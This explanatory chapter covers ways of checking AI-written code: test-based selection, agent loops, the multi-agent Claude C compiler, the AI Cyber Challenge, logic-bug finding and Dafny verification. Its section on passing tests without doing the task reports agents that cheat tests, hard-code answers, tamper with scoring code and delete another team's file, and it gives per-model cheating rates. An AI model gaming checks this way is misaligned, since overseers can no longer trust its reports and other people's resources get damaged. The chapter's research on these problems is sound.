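More attempts raise the chance that the system returns a program, but about two thirds of the programs it returns are wrong however many attempts it makes. Only a better model or stricter tests can lower that share. For 90% of accepted programs to be right, the tests must pass no more than 4.8% of wrong programs from the model that is right 30% of the time, and no more than 0.6% from the weaker model, which is right 5% of the time.

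The limit doesn't apply to CodeT in the same way, because CodeT compares programs with each other. Suppose 5% of the programs are right, every wrong program behaves differently, and all of them pass about the same number of tests. The right programs then form the largest group, and they stand out more as the model writes more programs. But if 8% of the programs share one mistake, writing more programs makes CodeT more likely to choose a program with that mistake.

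### When more attempts make things worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on real models. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model and used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests, to find the false accepts. One problem is to return only the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

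The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, even an unlimited number of attempts couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same trend even if wrong programs pass the tests at the same rate for every model. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

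The team also considered the harm a wrong program can do. They gave each right program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false accept, and did not penalize computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

Every attempt at a given problem has the same odds, but the best number of attempts is small rather than zero because the problems left over are harder, as with retries in the last section. Suppose a model's programs are right 30% of the time on half the problems and 5% of the time on the rest, with a = 0.1 and a penalty of 1. The first few attempts mostly produce accepted programs for the easy problems, and most of those programs are right. After that, the problems still without an accepted program are mostly hard ones, where most accepted programs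 are wrong. The average payoff peaks at about 0.20 after six attempts and then falls towards 0.16.

The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. False accepts rose steeply as attempts increased for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the team couldn't explain the difference.

People wrote all of these tests. Stroebl and colleagues left model-written tests as an open question, but noted that such tests could make the problem worse and would reject some correct programs.

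Later results for a small model support that concern. In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write programs and tests for 1,345 problems from four benchmarks. On average, 14.6% of its tests and 19.0% of its programs were correct. Using its tests to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of correct programs to just 22.1%, and CodeT raised it to 22.9%.

### Improving the tests along with the programs

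Hu and colleagues designed CoSPlay to improve both at once, without any tests known to be correct. The model first lists ways to solve the problem and ways each solution might fail, and uses these to write 16 programs and 16 tests. For each test input, it works out the expected output four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. The system then runs up to five rounds of the following steps:

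1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. It finds the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass, and has the model write a different one. The test may share a mistake with those few programs.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails, since they don't help it choose.

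If several programs tie at the end, the system runs them on random inputs and picks one from the largest group with matching outputs.

CoSPlay raised the small Qwen model's best-of-16 score from 22.1% to 33.2% and the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%. CURE-7B, which was trained with 4,500 sets of known-correct tests, scored 32.9% without CoSPlay.

Most of CoSPlay's gain came from choosing better among programs. The programs' average accuracy rose only from 19.0% to 23.3%, but using the improved tests to choose among the original Qwen programs already gave a score of 31.9%.

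A correct test isn't necessarily useful, though. On Codeforces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, 85.0% of the final tests were correct, the highest share on any of them, but the best-of-16 score was only 16.8%. The model rarely wrote a correct program for those problems, and some of the correct tests may have been too easy to expose the wrong programs.

Stronger models gained less. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 65.7% to 68.2% on a smaller sample with equal numbers of problems from each benchmark. It gained 10.7 points on Codeforces, which implies that it gained nothing overall on the other three. Hu and colleagues argue that a strong model's programs and tests are already good, so replacing them mostly adds noise. A very weak model, by contrast, generates so many wrong tests that passing them is no longer a sign of a correct program.

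*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system on 164 Java problems using GPT-4o-mini. The system has the model fix compiler errors, then failures on the example tests that come with the problem, then warnings from a static analyser. It then generates more tests and has the model fix any failures. It also plants small errors in the code to see whether the new tests catch them. The table shows the average number of problems solved after each stage, judged by hidden tests.

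| Stage | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|
| First program, no feedback | 117.5 |
| Compiler errors | 125.3 |
| Supplied example tests | 130.4 |
| Static analysis | 130.5 |
| Tests written by the model | 132.5 |
| Tests from EvoSuite, a test generator | 132.6 |

The compiler and the supplied tests account for 12.9 of the 15.1 extra problems. The model's own tests added two, which is less than the variation between runs. EvoSuite added almost nothing, because it takes a program's current behaviour as the expected answer. Its tests can detect later changes to the program, but not errors already in it.

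With LLMLOOP, the chance of solving a problem within ten runs rose from 76.2% to 90.2%. The baseline called the model only once per run, without feedback, while each stage of LLMLOOP could retry up to five times. LLMLOOP starts at temperature zero. If the baseline did too, its ten runs would have been nearly identical, and ordinary resampling at a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap.

LLMLOOP lets the model change the program, the test or both when a test the model wrote fails. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model can also decide when to stop. The model has to be able to change its tests because they are often wrong, but it could also remove a test that had found a real bug.

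### A C compiler built by 16 agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which its researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a much larger example of programming against tests. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions.

Each agent worked in its own container on a copy of the shared code. It claimed a task by adding a text file to a folder, worked on the task, merged its changes with the other agents' and released the claim. A script then started a new session. No agent managed the others, and none had internet access. Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000.

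Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source projects, and added new tests when he noticed a recurring mistake. He warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem if the verifier wasn't nearly perfect. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks on each change.

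The agents could divide up hundreds of separate tests, but compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, so they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and the test could narrow it down further. Each agent could then work on different files.

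The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. It also compiled large projects such as SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

The compiler still had serious limitations. It couldn't compile some projects, and its machine code with all optimisations on was slower than GCC's with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable file, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. On x86 processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for this code, so it called GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

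### Did the agents fit the compiler to its tests?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and won't generalise. He uses this to argue for proof, since a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests, while a proof covers every input. He gives no example of a hard-coded value there.

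Chris Lattner, who created the major C compiler Clang, reached a similar but milder view after reading the code (Lattner 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He compared the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but said several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests. He doubted that it would work well beyond its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

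Csmith and YARPGen are compiler fuzzers, which generate random C programs to find ones that a compiler translates wrongly without any warning. One user reported on the project's GitHub page that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. These generators produce much stranger arithmetic than most programmers write, but 14% is still a high rate for a compiler that passes 99% of its test suites.

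John Regehr, whose research group built YARPGen and Csmith, then checked how extensive the problem was. In *claude c compiler*, Regehr (2026) describes running YARPGen repeatedly, cutting each failing program down to a few lines and asking OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs. It also mistranslated none of about 200,000 programs from Csmith, which he hadn't used to find any of the bugs.

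That is good evidence against the strong form of de Moura's charge. If the agents had built the compiler around its test cases, 11 small repairs shouldn't have been enough to make it work on hundreds of thousands of unrelated programs. Regehr says it could easily have been too specialised to repair. The bugs were mostly general mistakes about number types, such as treating an unsigned number as signed when changing its size. None was described as involving a hard-coded test answer.

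De Moura and Lattner were still right that the test suites missed a lot. Regehr says the bugs are basic ones that a serious compiler wouldn't have, and he expects more in the parts of C that his tools don't generate. With no failures in 200,000 programs, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 65,000, but only for the kind of program the tool generates. De Moura himself says that property-based testing, which also uses generated inputs, would probably have caught the hard-coding. The easiest improvement to Carlini's set-up would have been to include a fuzzer from the start.

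### Passing tests without doing the task

A program can also pass every test and work correctly, yet still be written in a way that a project's maintainers would reject. Tests don't usually measure whether code is readable or duplicates existing code. Carlini assigned one agent just to merge duplicated code, and rated the result well below what an expert Rust programmer would write. Regehr did not want to try to understand it. Stroebl and colleagues found that false accepts on HumanEval were harder to read than correct programs, with worse naming and commenting. A reviewer who rejects messy code might therefore catch some wrong programs too.

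Sometimes an agent passes the tests without doing what the user asked, which researchers call reward hacking. Carlini says Claude "simply cheats" when its compiler calls GCC for the 16-bit code. A test that checks only whether the kernel starts would still pass. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often hard-code the answers to tests or tamper with the tests.

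In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the code that scores the work. The rate at which models took these shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the cases, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

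The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks for agents. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

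Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming a test. In one task, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures therefore don't estimate how often agents fool a test suite, and they aren't comparable with Thaman's, which come from different tasks. But they show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

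Even a low rate of cheating can cause trouble when a system keeps trying until the tests pass. If an agent solves a very hard task properly in 1% of runs and cheats its way past the tests in 4%, four out of five passing results will be cheats.

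## Analysers, fuzzers and automatic patching of security flaws

Most tests check that a program does what its users want. A security flaw lets an attacker make the program do something else, often with an input that no ordinary user would send, so a program can pass all its tests and still be unsafe.

Some flaws break rules that hold for every program. For example, no program should read memory beyond the area it reserved, and a tool can detect that without any information about the program's purpose. Other flaws break rules specific to one program, such as which customers may see which bank account. A general-purpose detector can't find those because it has no description of the rule.

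### How often generated code is insecure

One baseline comes from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode, which sells security testing, gave 11 new models 80 programming tasks covering four languages and four categories of flaw. Across the more than 100 models it has tested so far, an average of 56% of the programs avoided the flaw in question, compared with 55% in its first report. GPT-5.5 did best of the new models, at 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

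Veracode's business depends on customers worrying about insecure code. Its tasks are ones where security matters, so the figures don't mean that 44% of all generated code is unsafe. According to Veracode's press release *LLMs are getting smarter but not safer* (2026), the prompts gave no security guidance, so a programmer who asked for secure code might get better results.

The average combines results that vary widely between flaws. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), an infographic from the same research, reports that the models avoided cross-site scripting only 15% of the time. In this flaw, a website displays text from one user without disabling any code in it, and other visitors' browsers run that code. If the four categories count equally, the models must have averaged about 70% on the other three.

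### A static analyser in the loop

The models in Veracode's tests got no feedback from an analyser. *LLM-based Interactive Code Generation* (Shaikhelislamov, Drobyshevskiy and Belevantsev, 2025) measured the effect of adding it. Their framework, CodePatchLLM, compiles the model's program, runs a static analyser called Svace on it, and puts any errors and warnings into a new prompt that asks the model to fix them. The researchers tested it on four older models, using three sets of short tasks in Java and Python.

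One mistake they hope to catch can occur when someone asks GPT-3.5 for a Python function that checks whether a script exists. The model may write a line that runs the script instead, which is dangerous if a stranger supplied it. An analyser can detect the risky call without any information about the request.

The main result is a 19.1% reduction in warnings for Java after one round of fixes. The English abstract calls this an absolute reduction, so the share of Java programs with a reported problem fell by 19.1 percentage points, not by about a fifth. The figure matches the average of the four models' Java rates, which were 10% for CodeGen2, 12.5% for CodeLlama, 16.2% for GPT-3.5 and 37.9% for Codex. If those are the rates before repair, the loop removed nearly every problem it found. If they instead count problems "detected and fixed", as the English caption describes them, some problems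 may have remained. The rates also include compiler errors, so part of the improvement is unrelated to security.

On average, the revisions did not change the share of programs that passed their tests, but results for individual models and task sets changed a lot. CodeLlama's pass rate on one set of Java tasks rose from 12.0% to 25.0%, while GPT-3.5's on another fell from 62.4% to 50.3%, evidently because some of the fixes broke programs that had worked.

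Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean fewer flaws. Suppose 22 of 100 programs are unsafe. An analyser flags 12 of them, misses the other 10, and also flags 8 safe programs. The model revises all 20 flagged programs until the warnings stop. It repairs nine of the 12 unsafe ones, but in the other three it only moves the dangerous line into a function that the analyser doesn't follow. No warnings remain, but 13 programs are still unsafe, and there could be more if some of the revisions introduced new flaws.

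As in the Venice study, Shaikhelislamov and colleagues counted warnings with the same analyser that guided the repairs, so neither experiment can show how large this gap is. They acknowledge that CodePatchLLM doesn't guarantee safer code, because so much depends on the checking tool. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report that models often hallucinate when trying to fix static-analysis alerts, and do poorly on complex or uncommon ones.

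### The AI Cyber Challenge

An input that crashes a program is stronger evidence than a warning, because anyone can rerun the program and see the crash. The largest test of systems that work from such evidence was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organisers' data. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

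The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines. Each team's system worked without human help for about 143 hours, with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. It earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw, for patches, for judging static-analysis reports, and for linking findings that belonged to the same flaw. A patch was worth up to six points and a triggering input up to two.

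Many memory errors don't crash a program by themselves. The teams therefore compiled the C projects with sanitisers, which add checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. A fuzzer can then treat any crash as a finding.

Fuzzers usually start from a few sample inputs, change them at random and keep the ones that reach new code. This works well on many C programs, but random changes rarely produce a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed file, and a program that rejects its input early never reaches the flaw. A language model can read the code and work out which format it expects. The systems differed a lot, but a typical one worked like this:

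1. The model writes Python scripts that generate starting inputs, and several fuzzers run on them in parallel.
2. Static analysers and the model pick out suspicious places in the code and discard the unlikely ones.
3. An agent tries to write an input that causes a crash at one of the remaining places. Its failed attempts go to the fuzzers as new starting inputs, and the fuzzers tell the agent which code they have reached.
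4. Once there is a crash, an agent looks for the cause and writes a patch.
5. The system rebuilds the project, runs the crashing input again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the agent revises the patch.

Five teams used models both to help the fuzzers and to write crashing inputs directly. The other two searched with fuzzers and used models only in supporting roles.

#### What the systems found

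Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 found, although DARPA describes them as 68% of the flaws identified. At the semifinal a year earlier, the equivalent rates were 37% for finding and 25% for patching.

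The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these and 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. The teams kept using their systems after the final, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

To see how much the models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer couldn't, which they credit mainly to the language models. Many of the 22 required input in a complicated format, or input that met a condition a random change would almost never satisfy. But 15 of them were in tasks where the system was given a recent change to the code and so knew roughly where to look, which is easier than searching a whole project.

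The final scores are weaker evidence about the techniques. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept running after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only the basic techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three.

The contest also tested the value of a crash as evidence. The organisers sent out 13 static-analysis reports, five of them false. Three teams relied mainly on matching each report to a crash they had already produced, a method that can confirm a report but can't show that one is false. Two of them made no mistakes in eight verdicts, while Team Atlanta matched crashes to two false reports. Two teams let a model judge all 13 reports; one got nine right and the other ten.

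#### The cost per task

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but this is not the average cost of a security patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any single success as a task, whether a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a link between findings. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, which implies about 2,400 successes. That number probably includes many duplicates, since only 63 flaws were planted and one system alone generated more than 1,200 triggering inputs for the same flaw.

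DARPA counted 54 flaws as patched, 43 planted and 11 real. Dividing the total by 54 gives about $6,600 per flaw. That is too high for a single system, because seven teams paid to work on the same flaws, but it is a better estimate of the price of a patch than $152.

#### Fuzzers and models since the final

Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, but fuzzers are still needed. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google regularly runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the model-based tool Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Comparing the tools' regular runs tends to underestimate the overlap, probably because a flaw often gets fixed before the other tool can find it. Separate experiments put the overlap at about 60%. Even so, there were many flaws that only one of the tools could find, and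 Groß recommends using both. Neither tool can show that no flaws remain. That requires a proof of the kind described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

### Patches that stop the crash but are wrong

A crash reliably shows that a program has a flaw. If the crash no longer occurs after a patch, that is much weaker evidence that the flaw is gone, because the patch may block only the one input that the system tried.

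Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the crashing inputs and sanitiser reports for all 63 planted flaws to two agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the other specialised in security patches. Each patched program had to build, run on the crashing input without crashing and pass the project's tests, and then two people reviewed the patch.

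| | Claude Code | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Flaws with a patch that the reviewers also approved | 33 | 31 |
| Share of apparent fixes that were wrong | 38% | 46% |

Judged by the automatic checks alone, the specialised agent looks better. Human review reverses the order.

Many of the bad patches removed the symptom but not its cause. When a program hung in an endless loop, for example, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of passes. With a limit of one million passes, the countdown function from the first section would return for every x, but for large even numbers it would stop before reaching zero. Other patches fixed one copy of a mistake and left the rest. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours along edges, and another stopped a crash by creating a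 memory leak.

The competing systems made the same kinds of mistake, though mostly less often than these two agents. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, as were 79% of those from Trail of Bits, which came second. For two other teams the figures were 32% and 23%, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish's patches were all correct. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which may have helped, but its strict filtering of patches and the different mix of challenges it succeeded on may also explain the result.

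The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch. These precautions are sensible, but the teams differed in so many other ways that the contest can't show how much each precaution helped. Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably write fewer bad patches, but the automatic checks can still pass a bad patch, so someone has to read the ones that pass.

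Cross-site scripting, the flaw that Veracode's models handled worst, doesn't crash anything, so there is no crash to rerun when testing a fix. *SlicePatch*, a repair system for the web language PHP, replays a known attack, records how the program handles it, and gives the model that record to work from. Its developers say that web applications still need better ways to check whether a patch is correct.

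### More reports than people can fix

Reliable patching matters more now that models find flaws quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects. The maintainer of radare2, a program for examining other software, signed up and received 372 reports two weeks later. Each included a sanitiser crash log and steps to reproduce the crash. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), he writes that he could test all of them and found no false alarms. He had already used fuzzers, static analysers and another company's AI scanner on the code.

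Radare2 has more than a million lines of code, and its maintainer works on it mostly alone, as a hobby. The project's policy is to fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

Large companies have the same problem. At Microsoft, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April 2026 alone, faster than engineers could patch them. ProPublica reported this from a recording of a company meeting.

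The radare2 reports were easy to trust because a sanitiser had confirmed each one. False alarms are a bigger worry when a model finds flaws only by reading the code. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent tests in which models that detected nearly every real bug also described plausible flaws in code that developers had already fixed.

### Logic bugs

Sanitisers don't detect logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules. If a database leaves a matching row out of a search result, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows which rows should appear can tell that the result is wrong. Programmers often don't write such rules down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls them invariants, and unlike the loop invariants described earlier, they can concern any part of a program.

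The study compares four ways of using a model to find these bugs:

- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the source code, forms a guess about what might be wrong and tests it.
- **Informal correctness proof:** the model tries to argue in ordinary prose that the code is correct. A step that it can't justify may point to a bug.
- **Model-assisted fuzzing:** the model helps a fuzzer to generate inputs.
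- **Model-driven symbolic execution:** the model directs a tool that runs the program on unknowns instead of particular values, and works out which inputs would lead down each path.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment on 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in an image library and four in two compression libraries. The team gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and it got credit for a bug if any input produced different results in the old and fixed versions. Each method had three runs per bug.

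In the blind trials, the model had only the code. In the informed trials, it also had the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | Bugs found blind, of 21 | Bugs found when given the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

The two simplest methods did far better than the two that used specialised tools. Even the 13 in the last row came from the model reading the code before it used the symbolic execution tool.

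A fuzzer can produce millions of inputs, but it can't detect a wrong output on its own unless the program crashes. To catch other errors, someone has to turn the rule the code should follow into a check that a computer can run, and the inputs still have to reach the faulty code. A language model can start from the rule and look directly for a place where the code breaks it.

The rule also mattered much more than the choice between reviewing and proving. It raised the number of bugs found by code review from 11 to 20 and by informal proof from 8 to 21. When the model missed a bug in the blind trials, it had usually failed to work out what the code was supposed to do, or at least hadn't checked that particular rule.

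Claude Mythos 5's result of 11 out of 21 isn't directly comparable with Cuadron and Gupta's finding that agents judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time, because the two tests were scored differently. Cuadron and Gupta's agents lost marks for rejecting good code, whereas Claude Mythos 5 could submit hundreds of useless inputs without penalty. The grader also had the fixed version of each program to compare with. A developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have that, and has to decide which of the model's reports to believe.

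Plain code review also became effective only recently. Of the nine models that tried it in the blind setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Judged by Sonnet 4.5's result alone, code review would have looked almost as ineffective as fuzzing.

The bugs and their fixes were public, so some of the models may have memorised them during training. The team checked for this by asking the models about the bugs without showing them the code. Stronger evidence comes from previously unreported flaws that the team found in macOS, the Linux kernel, the Rust compiler and Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips.

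Two of these finds are verifier bugs that cause false accepts. Linux has a checker that inspects small programs written in a format called eBPF before the kernel runs them, and the Rust compiler checks that ordinary Rust code can't misuse memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that informal proofs exposed more than 100 cases where the Linux checker could accept an unsafe program, and several dozen problems with Rust's guarantees, one of them more than seven years old.

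Informal proof may have worked so well here because the rule is obvious, namely that a safety checker must never accept an unsafe program. The model therefore starts with the kind of information that let it find all 21 bugs in the benchmark.

People still had to confirm the results. Carlini, who also worked on this study, isn't a Rust expert, so he had experienced Rust developers check the compiler bug before he reported it. He has held back other bugs until they can be checked, because he didn't want to flood the project with poor reports. The benchmark runs also turned up 316 bugs the team hadn't been looking for. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

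A model can also write a detector where none exists. In an earlier Anthropic project, an agent inferred properties that Python libraries should have and wrote property-based tests for them. The project found hundreds of possible bugs in popular libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, and people again reviewed each one before reporting it. The tests can then run after every later code change without a model.

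Specialised tools can be worth building when a project has none. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security company Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system with its own new programming language. Over six months, the company's agents built several tools, including a static analyser for the language and a model of the system in Lean. The tools uncovered serious flaws, including a missing check that put account holders' funds at risk. The work in Lean also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library.

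## Writing code and proof together in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Unlike a test suite or a fuzzer, a program verifier covers every input, but the model must write both the program and enough of a proof for the verifier to accept it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model writes possibly buggy code from a plain English description. In most of the work below, the model receives a ready-made specification, which we assume for now is the right one.

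### A loop that adds the numbers up to n

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, use a Dafny method that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. This is an equivalent version without its proof:

```dafny
method AddUpTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller has to satisfy, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it and reports that it couldn't prove the postcondition.

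Because Dafny can't run the loop for every `n`, it checks a single pass that stands for all of them. The only facts about `i` and `s` that carry over from one pass to the next are the loop invariants. This loop has none, so afterwards Dafny can use only the fact that `i < n` is false, which doesn't rule out an arbitrary value of `s`, such as 17.

Two invariants fix this:

```dafny
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i && i <= n
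    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
```

Dafny now checks three things:

1. The invariants hold before the first pass. Both i and s are 0, and 0 × 1 / 2 is 0.
2. Each pass preserves them. Suppose s = i(i + 1)/2 and i < n. The pass raises i by one and adds the new value to s, which gives i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. That is the same formula for the new i. Since i was less than n, the new i is at most n.
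3. They imply the postcondition once the loop ends. At that point i is not less than n, and the first invariant says it is at most n, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

All three hold, so the method is correct for every n ≥ 0. Dafny also proves automatically that the loop ends, because n − i shrinks on every pass.

The first invariant looks too obvious to write down, but the proof fails without it. The loop's exit condition guarantees only that i is at least n. If i could be n + 5, the formula would give the wrong total.

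Now swap the two lines in the loop:

```dafny
    s := s + i;
    i := i + 1;
```

This version stops one number too early, so for n = 3 it returns 3 instead of 6. Without invariants, Dafny gives the same error as for the correct program. With the two invariants above, the second check fails, because the first pass raises i to 1 but leaves s at 0, and the formula requires s to be 1. The model could switch to `s == i * (i - 1) / 2`, which this loop preserves, but then the third check fails.

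No other invariant would make the loop verify. When n is 3, the loop ends with i = 3 and s = 3. Any invariant that passes the first two checks must be true at that point, but the postcondition is false there, so the third check must fail.

### What a rejection means

A rejection can mean that the program is wrong or only that the proof is incomplete. A post on Dafny's blog gives an example of an incomplete proof, in which Dafny rejects a correct method for integer square roots until someone adds the invariant `r*r <= N`. The post also mentions a third possible cause, a wrong specification.

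A model that gets such an error has to work out whether the program has a bug or only lacks an invariant. It may rewrite a correct program if it mistakes a missing invariant for a bug, and after the opposite mistake it can add annotations until the budget runs out. Dafny can give a counterexample for some failures, but this shows a state in which the check fails, which is not always one the program can reach. For the correct sum without invariants, "n = 3, i = 3, s = 17" would be a valid counterexample to the check, although the program never reaches that state. An ordinary test is more useful here, since the two versions return 6 and 3 for n = 3.

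The ambiguity also affects scoring. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified projects in Lean, counts only fully solved tasks, partly because the code may violate a specification that the agent left unproved.

How easily a program verifies also depends on how it is written. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) had a model solve each of 73 tasks in four styles, combining arrays or lists with loops or recursion. All 292 programs passed example tests before the model added proof annotations for Why3, another program verifier. Why3 accepted 96 at first and 154 (52.7%) after two rounds of repair. Some of the other 138 may have bugs that the examples missed, but many are probably correct programs with incomplete proofs. Writing all four versions produced at least one verified program for 49 tasks, only slightly more than the 44 for the best single style.

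*P³* (2026) has the model plan the program and its proof together, so that it can choose an algorithm it will be able to prove correct. On a set of 77 classical algorithms in Lean, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40.3% with this method and 35.1% with the better of two baselines, a difference of four problems.

### How Dafny, Verus and Lean check a proof

According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), Dafny translates the annotated program into Boogie, an intermediate language made for verification, then turns the result into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver searches for values that make a formula true, or shows that there are none.

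Dafny effectively has the solver search for values that would break each check. For the second check on the sum, the solver looks for integers with 0 ≤ i < n and s = i(i + 1)/2, but s + (i + 1) ≠ (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the check passes. If it finds some or reaches no answer, Dafny reports an error. Z3 sometimes reaches no answer on a true formula, especially one that multiplies variables together, which causes a false reject.

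Verus works much the same way for Rust programs, but Rust's ordinary integers have a fixed size. With 32-bit unsigned integers, the sum overflows once n reaches 92,682. Verus would reject the method until someone added an upper limit on n or used a larger type. Dafny's `int` has no largest value, which makes the proof easier but less faithful to how the machine does arithmetic.

In Lean, the model usually has to write much more of the proof. It could define the sum as a recursive function and prove the formula by induction, first for 0 and then for n + 1, assuming it holds for n. Those two steps correspond to Dafny's first two checks. Lean has commands called tactics that can do the algebra, but the model has to choose them and name the library theorems they need.

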